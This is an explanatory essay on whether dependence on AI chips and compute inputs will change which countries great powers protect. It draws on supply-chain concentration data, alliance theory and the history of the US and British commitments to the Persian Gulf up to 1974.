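# Will dependence on chips and computing resources change which countries the great powers protect?

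## What is a security guarantee, and what does AI computing depend on?

A security guarantee is a state's promise, formal or implied, to help defend another state against attack. Great powers, the few states strong enough to fight far from home, make such promises for reasons such as containing a rival, keeping a friendly government in office, or holding a harbour or strait. They have also sometimes protected places that produced something they needed, and the standard example is the Persian Gulf, with its oil.

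Training and running AI systems takes processing capacity, or compute. Providing it requires chips, the machines that make them, several obscure metals, a great deal of electricity, and data centres. A small number of firms and countries supply most of these compute inputs. Will the states that need them protect the places that supply them, and will the protection lapse once the need passes? Answering these questions requires a way to grade protection and a map of which states depend on which suppliers, and for what.

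### The ladder of commitments

The table below ranks seven kinds of security commitment between states by how much each legally obliges the guarantor to do. The examples are American because the United States is the guarantor in most of the cases relevant to AI.

| Commitment | Example | What the guarantor must do | Who can revoke it | What makes it believable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence pact | North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 | Assist a member under attack, by means of its own choosing | Any member can leave on a year's notice; since 2023 a US president needs the consent of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate | Ratification, joint commands, troops in place |
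| Law with deliberate ambiguity | Taiwan Relations Act, 1979 | Supply defensive arms and keep the capacity to resist an attack; no duty to fight | Congress | A long record of arms sales, and US forces nearby |
| Executive order | The 2025 order on Qatar | Treat an attack as a threat to the United States and respond as the president sees fit | Any president, with a signature | The word of the president in office |
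| Defence-partner status | Afghanistan as a "major non-NATO ally", 2012 | Give access to equipment loans, surplus arms and research programmes | The president, after notifying Congress | Very little, unless training and troops come with it |
| Troops and bases without a promise | The US base in Djibouti | Keep to the terms of the lease | Either government, under those terms | Soldiers in the line of fire |
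| Arms sales | Anti-tank missiles for Ukraine, from 2018 | Deliver what the contract lists | The president or Congress can stop deliveries | Years of shared training and spare parts |
| Joint declaration | Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, 2025 | Nothing binding | Any signatory, at any time | Money and laws that follow it |

The ladder includes arms sales and joint declarations, which are not strictly guarantees, because they are often all that a country gets and because governments sometimes build on them later. Ukraine had both. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia pledged to respect Ukraine's borders in return for Ukraine giving up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. Russia broke that pledge in 2014 and again on a far larger scale in 2022. The United States then sent Ukraine many weapons but no combat troops.

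The guarantees that are strongest in law are not always the most believable. Even the North Atlantic Treaty requires each member to take only the action it "deems necessary", which could in principle be quite modest. A base does not oblige the United States to defend the host country, yet a president would find it very hard to ignore an attack that killed American soldiers. Thomas Schelling, the American strategist, made this point about West Berlin in *Arms and Influence* (1966). The small Western garrison could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but the deaths of its soldiers would have left Washington little room to stand aside. A formal title, by contrast, can provide little protection. Washington named Afghanistan a major non-NATO ally in 2012, withdrew its troops in 2021, and cancelled the status the following year.

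Every commitment exposes the two sides to opposite risks. Political scientists, following a 1984 article by Glenn Snyder, call them entrapment and abandonment. Entrapment is the risk of being drawn into an ally's war. American officials feared this in the early 1950s because South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, wanted to resume the Korean War and reunify the peninsula by force. Abandonment is the risk of being left alone in one's own war. Even a treaty may not prevent this. France was bound by treaty to aid Czechoslovakia against Germany, but at Munich in September 1938 it agreed to hand over the Czechoslovak borderlands instead.

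Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A firm promise reassures the ally but may also embolden it, while a vague one leaves the guarantor free to choose its response but makes the ally less sure of its protection. The United States tries to balance these risks through strategic ambiguity, its practice of not saying whether it would fight for Taiwan.

### From mine to data centre

The finished AI chip that companies compete to buy combines several components in one package: a logic die that does the calculations, stacks of fast memory beside it, and a layer of fine wiring that connects them. Each component has its own suppliers.

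The supply chain for AI computing starts with minerals. The processor is a piece of silicon, but the power and optical parts around it use gallium, germanium and similar metals, which smelters recover in small quantities while refining something else. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, the US Geological Survey's yearly summary for that metal, put China's share of primary production at 99%. Supply is generally most concentrated at the refining stage. The International Energy Agency (IEA), the rich countries' energy-security body, calculated that the leading refining country held on average 72% of supply in 2025, up from 70% in 2023. That average excludes rare earths, a group of metals used mainly in magnets. According to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), the top supplier's share of rare earth refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025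 because of new plants in the United States and higher output in Malaysia. That figure is not quite consistent with another IEA analysis, which still lists rare earths with gallium, graphite and manganese as minerals of which China refines more than 90%.

Chipmaking equipment comes from a different set of countries, most of them American allies. The critical machine prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The leading-edge chips that AI needs require extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds machines that use it, according to Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026). This stage is a chokepoint, meaning that so few firms or places control it that losing one stops everything after it. The United States and Japan together supply over 70% of the other tools in a chip factory, or fab, according to a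 congressional staff memo, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hearing* (2026), though that figure is some years old.

The United States depends little on other countries for the design of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI compute. Chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest.

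Nvidia, however, owns no fabs and sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips under contract. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes, and current AI chips use the generations from 5 down to 3. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's fabrication at that level. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce judged in *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) that the 3-nanometre market had only one real supplier for the time being. Samsung and Intel lagged behind, and customers could not easily move their orders because they settle most designs one to three years in advance.

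South Korea leads in making the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, which stacks memory chips to feed data to the processor quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix held 50% of that market, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so the two Korean firms' shares can change quickly while the country keeps its lead. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

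Packaging of AI chips is concentrated in Taiwan. The leading process sets logic and memory side by side on a thin silicon layer of dense wiring, and TSMC essentially controls the capacity for it. In I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore's Law Slows*, an analyst at the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES put Taiwanese companies' share of packaging for data-centre AI chips at about 77% in 2024, or 90% without the memory assembly that mostly happens in South Korea. The analyst expected the share still to be near 70% in 2030. A government that counts new fabs on its own soil can easily overlook this stage. The staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee probably overstated the dependence when they wrote that virtually all American-made chips go to Taiwan for packaging. Intel packages chips in the United States and, as TrendForce noted, has been gaining customers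 who cannot get capacity at TSMC.

The last stage is the data centre and its power supply. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. No country dominates electricity generation as Taiwan dominates leading-edge chip production. China generates about a third of the world's electricity, far more than any other country, but Chinese companies owned only a little over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Five American companies owned more than 70%, with Google alone at around a quarter. These ownership figures, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), are broken down by the chips' owner, not their location. An American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi would count as American compute, though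 its physical protection would depend on the defences of the Emirates or another country.

### What Taiwan has a large share of

Figures for Taiwan's share of chipmaking are often confused, and the confusion matters because they range from about a fifth to about nine-tenths.

Taiwan has 19% of the world's capacity for making chips of all kinds, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee memo, slightly behind China's 21% and ahead of South Korea's 17% and Japan's 16%. Those figures are from about 2022, and the shares may have changed since. Most chips are older, simpler types that go into cars and household appliances, and China makes them in large numbers.

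A second figure covers only contract chipmaking, which excludes the chips that firms such as Intel make for themselves. TSMC took 72.5% of that market's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for the Chinese firm SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts the combined share of all Taiwanese firms at over 78%. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has a reason to prefer a high figure, but this one is broadly consistent with TrendForce's.

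Taiwan's share of global chipmaking capacity reaches 90% only for leading-edge logic chips. Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield* cites 2023 estimates by the US International Trade Commission that put Taiwan's share at 21% of all capacity and 92% of capacity for the most advanced logic chips. The German broadcaster DW reported that Taiwan accounted for nearly two-thirds of global semiconductor output, which would be a fair description of contract chipmaking but is about three times too high as a share of all chips.

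A security guarantee covers territory, so the relevant figure is the share of chips made in Taiwan rather than TSMC's total share. Epoch AI's 90% is TSMC's share, wherever its fabs are. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* gives a similar figure, about 90%, for chips made in Taiwan. The two shares are close now because TSMC keeps most of its leading-edge production in Taiwan, but they will diverge as its Arizona plants grow.

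### Buying from a supplier and depending on one

Dependence is the harm a state would suffer if a supply were cut, taking into account how long a replacement would take. Trade figures don't measure this harm, and they can make a state look less dependent than it is. Between 2021 and 2024 the United States bought only 18% of its imported gallium metal from China, less than from Canada (28%) or Japan (22%). But Canada produced no primary gallium in those years and Japan very little, so most of what they sold must have begun as Chinese metal or as scrap.

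China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. American imports of the metal still more than doubled in 2025, by Schnebele's estimate, at prices about 30% higher, so gallium evidently kept arriving by other routes. China's 99% share of production therefore gave it less control over American supply than one might expect, at least for a year and at that price.

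The amount a country spends on a material is a poor measure of how much it depends on it. The United States spent only about $15 million on imported gallium metal in 2025. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, yet when China restricted exports of seven of them in April 2025, some carmakers had to cut production or stop it for a time. The International Energy Agency estimated that China's wider controls of October 2025 would have put at risk $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China if they had taken full effect. The agency ranks minerals by risk according to how concentrated the supply is, whether buyers have substitutes or other ways to obtain the material, and how important the industries that use it are. Gallium scores badly partly because it is a by-product of aluminium production, and a higher gallium price does not lead producers to make more aluminium.

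A state can also become less dependent on a supplier, without buying less from it, by holding stocks that give it time to find a replacement. The IEA estimates that holding reserves of eleven high-risk materials would cost countries other than the dominant supplier less than $900 million a year in total.

Shortages can also mislead about which components AI computing depends on. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its leading-edge logic. Packaging and memory limited production that year much more than logic did, because Nvidia could outbid the makers of phones and laptops for space in the same fabs. If a war or a blockade closed those fabs, outbidding other buyers would no longer help, and logic, the easiest of the three to get in 2025, would take years to replace.

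### Telling whether chips changed a commitment

For any country that supplies compute inputs, the two questions are therefore whether a great power's commitment to it has moved up or down the ladder and, if so, whether compute inputs caused the move.

Security guarantees need separate entries for what leaders say, what they sign and what they do. A signed order raises a place's position on the scale of protection, but a president's remark about defending it does not. How the guarantor responds when missiles land is better evidence than either.

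The second test is harder, because countries that make important things are usually important for other reasons. South Korea dominates AI memory, but its defence pact with the United States dates from 1953, when it made no chips. The Netherlands joined the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, thirty-five years before ASML existed. Japan's treaty is nearly as old. Most of the allied chokepoints already had defence treaties when they became chokepoints, so the treaties are not evidence about AI's effect on protection. Taiwan is the main exception, since it makes nearly all the leading-edge chips and has no pact. Liu notes that the more cautious analysts do not expect economic interdependence to produce reliable military commitments by itself.

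A case would be convincing evidence that dependence on chips or computing resources leads a great power to protect a country if it met three conditions. The power's commitment would have grown after its dependence did, and the officials who made the commitment would have justified it by that dependence. The country would also have had no comparable claim to protection because of its bases, location or enemies. The evidence would be stronger still if the commitment weakened after production moved elsewhere.

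## Why would a state defend a place because it needs what the place produces?

A great power that needs a foreign good has reason to guarantee the defense of the place that makes it only if several conditions are all met. Losing the supply must do the great power serious harm, and a replacement must be slow to arrive. Someone must be able to cut the supply, and armed force must be able to stop them. Defending the place must be less of a burden than managing without the good. Finally, a promise must achieve something that an unannounced readiness to fight would not, usually by deterring the attacker.

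This reasoning can fail at any of these points. In September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil plant and Khurais oilfield, knocking out 5.7 million barrels a day, the largest outage by volume in modern oil history. The price of a barrel rose from $60 to $69. But Saudi Arabia restored the output in about two weeks, according to Krane and Finley's *The US Response to Attacks on Persian Gulf Oil Infrastructure* (2019), so even a record outage did limited harm. Military force may also be unable to protect the supply. A revolution in Saudi Arabia might reduce supply more than any missile attack, but John Glaser argued in *Does the U.S. Military Actually Protect Middle East Oil?* (2017) that foreign troops could do little about one short of an occupation on the scale of Iraq.

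### Four motives

The simplest motive is to keep the supply flowing, and it is strongest when the state's armed forces depend on the product. During the Cold War, NATO planners thought they would need Middle Eastern oil to win a long conventional war in Europe, and they expected the Red Army to overrun the region within a month or two, as Kelanic (2025) recounts in *China can't dominate the Middle East*. In peacetime, the greater worry was that high oil prices could slow Western growth and eventually shrink defence budgets. President Carter's 1980 pledge to defend the Gulf, the Carter Doctrine, responded to both fears.

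A state may also want to deny a supply to a rival, even if it can't use the supply itself. The United States and Britain secretly planned to wreck the Middle East's oil industry before Soviet troops could reach it. The plans would have kept the oil from the Red Army but ruined the countries that produced it. A protector that mainly wants to keep a supplier's output from a rival may not want the wells or factories left intact.

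A state may also want to avoid blackmail, where the supply still exists but a hostile government controls it and sets conditions on sales. The threat works only if that government can bear to lose the sales. Kelanic argues that the Soviet Union could have done so because it exported oil itself, gained from high prices and traded little with the West. She thinks China could not, because its government depends on economic growth and would have to use or sell any oil it controlled. If China kept all of that oil for itself, it would buy less elsewhere, leaving more for other importers.

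Analysts disagree about how real the danger of blackmail was. In *Article Review 64*, the political scientist Ellis Goldberg (2016) dismissed the idea that the Soviet Union could have dominated the Gulf in the 1970s and 1980s as nonsensical. He also doubted that states living off their oil would leave it in the ground for long. A 2009 study by RAND, the American policy research organisation, found no evidence that oil exporters had achieved important political goals through embargoes. But governments make commitments based on what they fear, and American officials in 1980 plainly feared such blackmail.

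The last motive is to influence price or access. A protector may hope that the supplier will raise output when prices climb, or sell to friendly countries first in a shortage. But it may gain little of this influence. According to *Challenged Hegemony*, a book on American power in the Gulf, the United States secures oil for the whole world economy at disproportionate cost to itself and gets little direct influence in exchange.

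Some of these motives remain even when the protecting state finds another source. A country that starts making the good at home has less reason to keep the foreign supply flowing, but it still has a reason to deny that supply to a rival that needs it. Charles Glaser made a related point in *How Oil Influences U.S. National Security* (2013), arguing that some threats to American security come from other countries' oil consumption, regardless of how much oil the United States uses.

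Glaser described several ways oil needs could lead to conflict. An enemy can weaken a state's armed forces by cutting off its oil. Oil can also make territory more worth fighting over. And a state that builds forces to protect its access to oil may alarm another state, which then arms in response and leaves both less safe. Glaser called this an access-driven security dilemma. Kelanic sees one in the Strait of Malacca, through which about 63% of China's oil imports pass. Chinese planners fear an American blockade there and want a navy that can operate farther from its coast. American planners read that navy as a sign of aggressive intent, so protecting a supply can raise the chance of a war that would interrupt it.

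### How vulnerability decides how far a state goes

Some great powers have gone to war for oil, while others have only stockpiled it. Rosemary Kelanic, a political scientist, tries to explain the difference in an article, *The petroleum paradox* (2016), and a book, *Black Gold and Blackmail* (2020). She first asks why great powers fear political embargoes on oil, which are very hard to enforce because oil trades on a world market. Her answer is that an oil shortage would cripple a country's armed forces as well as its economy.

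Kelanic measures a state's vulnerability by its petroleum deficit and its disruptibility. The petroleum deficit is the gap between the oil a state has at home and the oil it needs for its strategic objectives. Disruptibility is how easily an enemy could physically stop its imports. As vulnerability rises, a state should accept more burdensome remedies. The least burdensome is self-sufficiency, which includes stockpiling and conservation. The second is indirect control, which means keeping the oil in friendly hands, for example through an alliance with the producer. The most burdensome is direct control, which means seizing the oilfields. Germany in the early Nazi years relied on oil alliances and on saving fuel. Japan went to war in 1941 to take oil territory because it expected an Allied embargo.

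A security guarantee is a form of indirect control, so on this account a great power offers one when it is moderately vulnerable. Protection therefore does not simply increase with need. A less vulnerable power will stockpile what it needs and promise nothing, while a desperate one may conquer the supplier, so being indispensable is dangerous for a small producer next to a desperate great power.

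The evidence comes from a narrow set of countries. Muradova, reviewing the book, counted eleven full case studies and two shorter ones, all from Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan. Goldberg raised several objections to the earlier article. Britain took Mesopotamia after the First World War, but would still have had to ship its oil home past enemy submarines, and the convoy system had rescued its supplies during the war. Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 also fits the theory poorly, since the Soviet Union was then Germany's major supplier. Goldberg noted too that Western Europe had met its need for oil by buying from a wider range of sellers, a strategy missing from Kelanic's list.

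He also asked why Japan's leaders thought the nation's existence was at stake in 1940 but apparently did not during the oil crisis of 1973. Japan still depended heavily on imported oil, but by then it had become a democracy and an American ally, with access to a very different world economy. We therefore can't judge from import figures alone how far a government is prepared to go.

### Protection as one side of a bargain

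Kelanic's theory concerns what the great power fears, while the political scientist Inwook Kim (2019) looks at what the supplier offers in return for protection. *A crude bargain* describes this arrangement as petro-alignment, in which a great power provides security and an oil state adopts friendly oil policies. The oil state gives up some of its freedom to decide how much to pump and whom to favour.

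Kim's dissertation, *Crude Security*, argues that an oil producer's market power and location together determine what a great power offers it, ranging from a security guarantee, through strategic alignment and strategic favour, to neglect. Kim uses market share and spare capacity, meaning oil that producers could pump but normally don't, to distinguish producers that can steady the world price from those that can only upset it and those that just accept it. Location matters because a great power can project force into some places more easily than others. Kim tested the argument by comparing Saudi Arabia with Kuwait between 1970 and 1991, and Azerbaijan with Ecuador between 1990 and 2013. If he is right, a country that exports a valuable good can still expect neglect when it cannot move the market and its location has little strategic use.

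States have sometimes written this kind of exchange into treaties that join trade terms to military promises. Scholars had long observed that allies trade more with one another than other states do. *Trading for Security* (Long and Leeds 2006) examined European alliances before the Second World War and found support for the view that agreements linking trade and military commitments explain the pattern. That finding leaves open whether trade terms help bring an alliance about. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) addressed this question with data on both failed and successful alliance negotiations, matching similar negotiations with and without an offer of economic cooperation. Between 1860 and 1945, such an offer substantially raised the chance of agreement, by 36 percentage points on one estimate.

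Allies may not honor a treaty when an invasion comes. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, therefore studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or recently were. These states are so likely to be invaded that their allies are strongly tempted to desert them. His work suggests that trade provisions made even these alliances more credible.

This is decent evidence that economic terms can help to secure a military promise, but weaker evidence about chips or oil, because the treaties offered trade cooperation in general and the parties were European. Matching also cannot remove every hidden difference between talks that included trade and talks that did not. In his later book, as summarised by an H-Diplo/ISSF review forum, Poast argues that alliance talks succeed mainly when the parties agree about whom they would fight and how, and often fail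 when they disagree and have attractive alternatives. A commercial offer can help to close a deal between governments that already share an enemy, but it probably cannot create an alliance between governments that do not.

### Cheaper ways to be safe

An importer has four main alternatives to defending its supplier. It can buy the good elsewhere, stockpile it, use a substitute, or make it at home (onshoring), and it can combine these. John Glaser argued that the world coped with every oil shock since 1973 by raising output elsewhere, rerouting cargoes and releasing stored oil.

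Oil stockpiles can also tie buyer and seller together without a military promise. In 2006 Kuwait agreed to store crude in South Korea, and the state oil companies of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates later made similar arrangements in South Korea and Japan, according to KAPSARC, a Saudi energy research centre. The importer gets oil on its own soil, which closing a strait can't cut off, and the exporter gets a depot near its customers.

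China has relied heavily on these alternatives. A simple theory of dependence would predict that it guards the Gulf, because it is a great power with a large and exposed need for foreign oil. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Collins (2022) estimated that moving China's seaborne oil into pipelines and building a network of Middle Eastern bases could cost more than $50 billion a year. He thought Beijing was more likely to rely on inventories and markets. Kelanic's description three years later fits that forecast. China's only overseas base, in Djibouti, held about 400 marines and no aircraft. Electric vehicles had reached half of new car sales in China and, together with high-speed rail, had cut oil demand by 1.2 million barrels a day. China could also let the United States guard the Gulf.

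Onshoring also has limits. Colgan (2013) argued that the United States would gain little security by producing all its own oil, because in a global market a disruption anywhere raises the price everywhere. A country's exposure therefore depends on how much oil it uses, not how much it imports. The same applies to any good with a single world price. A domestic factory may add considerably more security when buyers cannot readily switch between suppliers.

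### When protection pays

A government choosing between protection and its alternatives faces a problem of expected costs. Glaser and Kelanic, in *Crude Strategy*, a 2016 collection of essays, put the question for oil: should the United States use its military to guarantee the flow from the Gulf? A simple version of the test is that protection pays on resource grounds if

r × L > F + w × W

Here r is the amount by which protection lowers the yearly chance of losing the supply, L is the guarantor's loss if that happens, and F is the yearly cost of the forces. The commitment may also draw the guarantor into a war it would otherwise have avoided. The added yearly chance of such a war is w, and the loss from it is W.

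The figures below are invented. Suppose protection lowers the yearly chance of losing a supply by 2 percentage points, and losing it would cost $3 trillion. The second column shows the same commitment after onshoring has halved that cost.

| | Before onshoring | After onshoring |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the supply is cut (L) | $3 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Fall in yearly chance of losing it (r) | 2 points | 2 points |
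| **Yearly benefit of protection** | **$60 billion** | **$30 billion** |
| Yearly cost of forces (F) | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Added war risk: 0.5% of $5 trillion (w × W) | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| **Yearly cost of protection** | **$55 billion** | **$55 billion** |
| Result | Worth $5 billion a year | Costs $25 billion a year more than it saves |

Onshoring removes the case for defending the supplier, even though the supplier and its enemies are the same in each column. In this example, protection stops being worth its cost once onshoring reduces the loss by more than one-twelfth, to below $2.75 trillion. The new factories also cost money, but once they are built, that money is spent and has no bearing on whether to keep the forces.

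Real costs are harder to estimate than those in the example. *U.S. Spending on its Military Commitments to the Persian Gulf*, by Gholz and Kelanic, argues that the cost of forces should ideally include the future equipment a country could do without, the extra expense of bases and training, and the occasional cost of operations and wars. No single budget line covers all of these. Estimates of the peacetime cost of the American presence in the Gulf have run from $0.5 billion to over $100 billion a year, according to Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, largely because analysts disagree about which overheads would disappear with the mission. The choice of estimate is enough to decide the example, since protection still pays after onshoring if forces cost $0.5 billion a year but didn't pay even before onshoring if they cost $100 billion.

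The benefit of protection is no easier to estimate. John Glaser thought peacetime forces in the Gulf did little to prevent disruptions, which would put r close to zero and make the size of the loss irrelevant. He wrote this nine years before the 2026 American war with Iran, and thought Iran was very unlikely to risk trying to close the Strait of Hormuz.

The added risk of war depends partly on how the protected state behaves. Kim and Woods (2016), in *Gas on the fire*, found, with some caveats, that an alliance with a great power made oil states more likely to start conflicts. An oil state may expect its patron to tolerate such a conflict, or even shield it from the consequences, because the patron needs the oil. The patron then risks entrapment, or being drawn into its ally's conflict, because the more valuable the supply, the harder it is to threaten to abandon the ally.

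Even the loss is partly a matter of judgement. In *Getting out of the Gulf* (2016), Kelanic and Charles Glaser argued that the trade-off is easier to assess when only prosperity is at stake, since nobody can put a reliable price on national security. The guarantor must also decide whose losses to count, and adding allies' losses to L can make almost any commitment look worthwhile. A writer in *War on the Rocks*, an online security journal, argued in 2019 that falling American oil imports did not justify leaving the Gulf, because the United States was protecting a world market and an international order as well as its own supply.

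### What the test leaves out

A state may keep defending a client whose product has become replaceable in order to protect its reputation, since other clients might otherwise wonder how long their own products will remain scarce. A harbour beside a busy strait has military value even if its hinterland produces nothing. A government may also defend a country because that country is a democracy, or because many voters have family there. Statistical studies have trouble separating trade from these other motives. *Trade and asymmetric alliances* presents evidence that strong states ally with weak ones partly to protect trade, while *Defense Pacts and International Trade* finds more trade between states that have a defence pact, which could mean that the pact led to the trade.

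Lobbying can distort the estimates a state uses to decide whether a place is worth defending. A company that would gain from protection has an incentive to give a high estimate of the loss. Goldberg pointed out that American oil producers in the 1950s and 1960s used import controls to keep the home market to themselves, and that treating oil as a strategic good helped domestic interests shape foreign policy.

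The test also leaves out the supplier's own choices. A supplier can court a second patron or limit what it gives the first. It may resist moves to produce its good elsewhere, because it could lose its protection if production moved. It may also decide that a patron's presence does it more harm than good. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, observed that much of the economic burden of the 2026 war with Iran would fall on Gulf states that had not necessarily chosen to fight it.

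## How far did oil create the American commitment to the Persian Gulf?

Oil was one of the main reasons the United States committed itself to defending the Persian Gulf in 1980, and probably the main reason it fought there in 1991. For the years before 1980, the official papers give more weight to air routes, airfields and communism than to oil. This fits poorly with the popular story that President Franklin Roosevelt promised the king of Saudi Arabia protection in exchange for oil when they met in 1945.

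### Aid, a meeting and a letter

By 1941 the war had stopped most pilgrims from traveling to Mecca, depriving Saudi Arabia of one of its main sources of foreign money. The American oil company working there wanted Washington to help the kingdom pay its bills. Roosevelt refused, telling the official responsible that he hoped the British could take care of the king, since Saudi Arabia was a little far afield for the United States.

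Roosevelt changed his mind two years later. Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1943), in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Egypt (Kirk)*, had American diplomats tell the king that Roosevelt had declared Saudi Arabia's defence "vital to the defense of the United States". This was a legal formula that made the kingdom eligible for Lend-Lease, the programme that supplied America's wartime allies, rather than a guarantee of protection. In its letter *The Secretary of State to the Lend-Lease Administrator (Stettinius)*, the State Department justified the aid mostly by geography. Saudi Arabia lay between two vital shipping routes and across the direct air route to India, and the army might want airfields there. The department also cited the king's great influence among Muslims. It mentioned oil only because the company's advance royalty payments were helping to keep the kingdom solvent.

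Officials did have oil in mind by then. The State Department's *Concern of the United States for the safeguarding and developing of petroleum*, a chapter of its published papers for 1944, continues a chapter from 1943 and opens with a letter from the oil company's president. But the United States produced well over half of the world's oil at the time, so it was interested in future supplies rather than meeting a present need.

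Jonathan Dembo's *Saudi Arabian Guests February 12-14, 1945* gives the usual account of Roosevelt's meeting with King Ibn Saud aboard an American cruiser. In this account, the Saudis needed a new protector as British naval power declined, and the Americans wanted a reliable source of oil for the post-war recovery. The State Department's memorandum *Roosevelt-Ibn Saud meeting (2-14-45)* (1945) covers Jewish refugees and Palestine, the independence of Syria and Lebanon, and irrigation. It contains nothing about oil and no promise to defend Saudi Arabia. Roosevelt did promise Syria and Lebanon support against France, but only "short of the use of force".

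The two men may have discussed oil without anyone writing it down. Even so, the king does not seem to have believed he had a guarantee. In December 1945 he told the American minister that he feared an attack by the rulers of Iraq and Transjordan, and asked Washington to tell Britain that the United States would not accept such an attack. Dean Acheson (1946), a senior State Department official, based his reply on the principles of the United Nations Charter.

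Truman (1950) gave the first real assurance in *President Truman to King Abdul Aziz Ibn Saud of Saudi Arabia*. He wrote that any threat to the kingdom would be "a matter of immediate concern to the United States", and that the two countries had common cause against communism. He did not mention oil. American officials had prepared the letter for a new ambassador to deliver before he began talks on renewing the lease of Dhahran airfield, which suggests that the airfield was at least part of the reason for the letter.

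Truman's letter was soon tested by Saudi Arabia's dispute with Britain, which acted for Abu Dhabi and Oman, over the Buraimi oasis. The king was astonished that the British had flouted the letter, according to a message in the State Department papers. In 1953 Eisenhower replied, in *President Eisenhower to King Ibn Saud*, that his government had redoubled its efforts to help the parties reach a settlement. Two years later a British-led force drove the Saudis out of the oasis, and the United States did not fight to stop it. Washington had promised concern, and it offered little more against Britain, its closest ally.

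### Britain leaves while it still needs the oil

Britain was the Gulf's real protector in these years, under treaties dating back to the nineteenth century. Its defence of Kuwait in 1961 is good evidence that oil can produce a military commitment. Kuwait supplied two-fifths of Britain's oil, sold it for sterling and kept more than £300 million in British currency, as Simon C. Smith recounts in *Britain’s Decision to Withdraw from the Persian Gulf*. Days after Kuwait became independent, Iraq's ruler claimed it as part of Iraq, and Britain quickly sent troops. A Foreign Office official had described the arrangements for oil and Kuwaiti investment as the linchpin of Britain's whole position in the Gulf.

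The British Treasury doubted that soldiers made the oil safer. Its officials argued that the producers needed the revenue too much to stop selling for long, and that Britain bought from too many of them to lose all its supply at once. OPEC, the producers' cartel, was the greater threat to the oil companies' profits, and troops could not counter it.

The Treasury also estimated in 1964 that defending Middle East oil cost £190 million a year, and it expected British companies' profits from that oil to rise to £200 million. On those figures, the forces would have had to prevent the loss of 95% of those profits every year to break even. The comparison was somewhat unfair because it left out the harm that an oil shortage would do to the rest of the economy, but the Treasury thought a serious shortage unlikely.

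Sir William Luce, Britain's senior official in the Gulf, called this reasoning "dangerously facile and naive". He said Arab governments were quite capable of harming their own economies for political reasons. The oil embargo of 1973 proved him right about that, but it lent less support to his case for keeping troops, because Saudi Arabia led the embargo and Britain had no forces there that could have prevented it.

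In January 1968 Britain announced that it would leave the Gulf by the end of 1971. Historians disagree about why. Shohei Sato argues that the Labour government, forced to devalue the pound in November 1967, wanted military cuts to justify cuts in social spending. Smith shows that ministers had already decided in July 1967 to leave by the mid-1970s, and that devaluation only brought the date forward. He gives most weight to a ceiling on defence spending and to the earlier decision to abandon the base at Aden, on which the defence of the Gulf relied. Neither explanation involves a fall in Britain's need for oil. *The Persian Gulf and British Defence Policy, 1956-1971*, an article in the Royal Air Force's journal, also concludes that Britain was less able to pay for the commitment but had the same interest in the region as before.

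The rulers then offered to pay for the troops. Reuters' *Sheikhs Make Offer to U.K* relayed British press reports that the offer was £25 million a year, which one newspaper said would cover the full cost of supporting the troops in the Gulf. Denis Healey, the defence secretary, told Parliament that the offer was not sufficient reason to reconsider the withdrawal (Hansard, 1968). A Treasury official privately called the offer a "useful red herring" for anyone who wanted to delay the withdrawal.

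The offer should have counted for more if the cost of the troops had been the only obstacle, but British ministers also doubted that the troops were effective. George Brown, then foreign secretary, conceded that the troops could not defend the oil supplies and that the producers needed Britain as a customer. In a later exchange recorded in Hansard, Healey reminded Parliament that Britain's attempt to protect its oil routes by force at Suez in 1956 had interrupted the supply.

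### From an embargo to the Carter Doctrine

The United States was fighting in Vietnam and did not want to replace Britain in the Gulf, so it tried to persuade the British to stay. President Nixon then relied on Iran and Saudi Arabia to keep order and sold both countries large quantities of weapons, with Iran receiving the most. This kept a friendly government in charge of the region's main waterway without committing American troops.

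In October 1973 Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to the United States because it was supporting Israel in a war with Egypt and Syria. Arab News' *The US-Gulf oil-for-security deal is dead* dates the exchange of protection for oil to this crisis, and reports that Henry Kissinger's first instinct was to seize the Saudi oilfields. American arms sales to Saudi Arabia grew afterwards, but the United States gave no Gulf state a new promise of defence. Its most durable response to the embargo was to coordinate emergency oil stocks with other importers through the International Energy Agency, which they set up in 1974.

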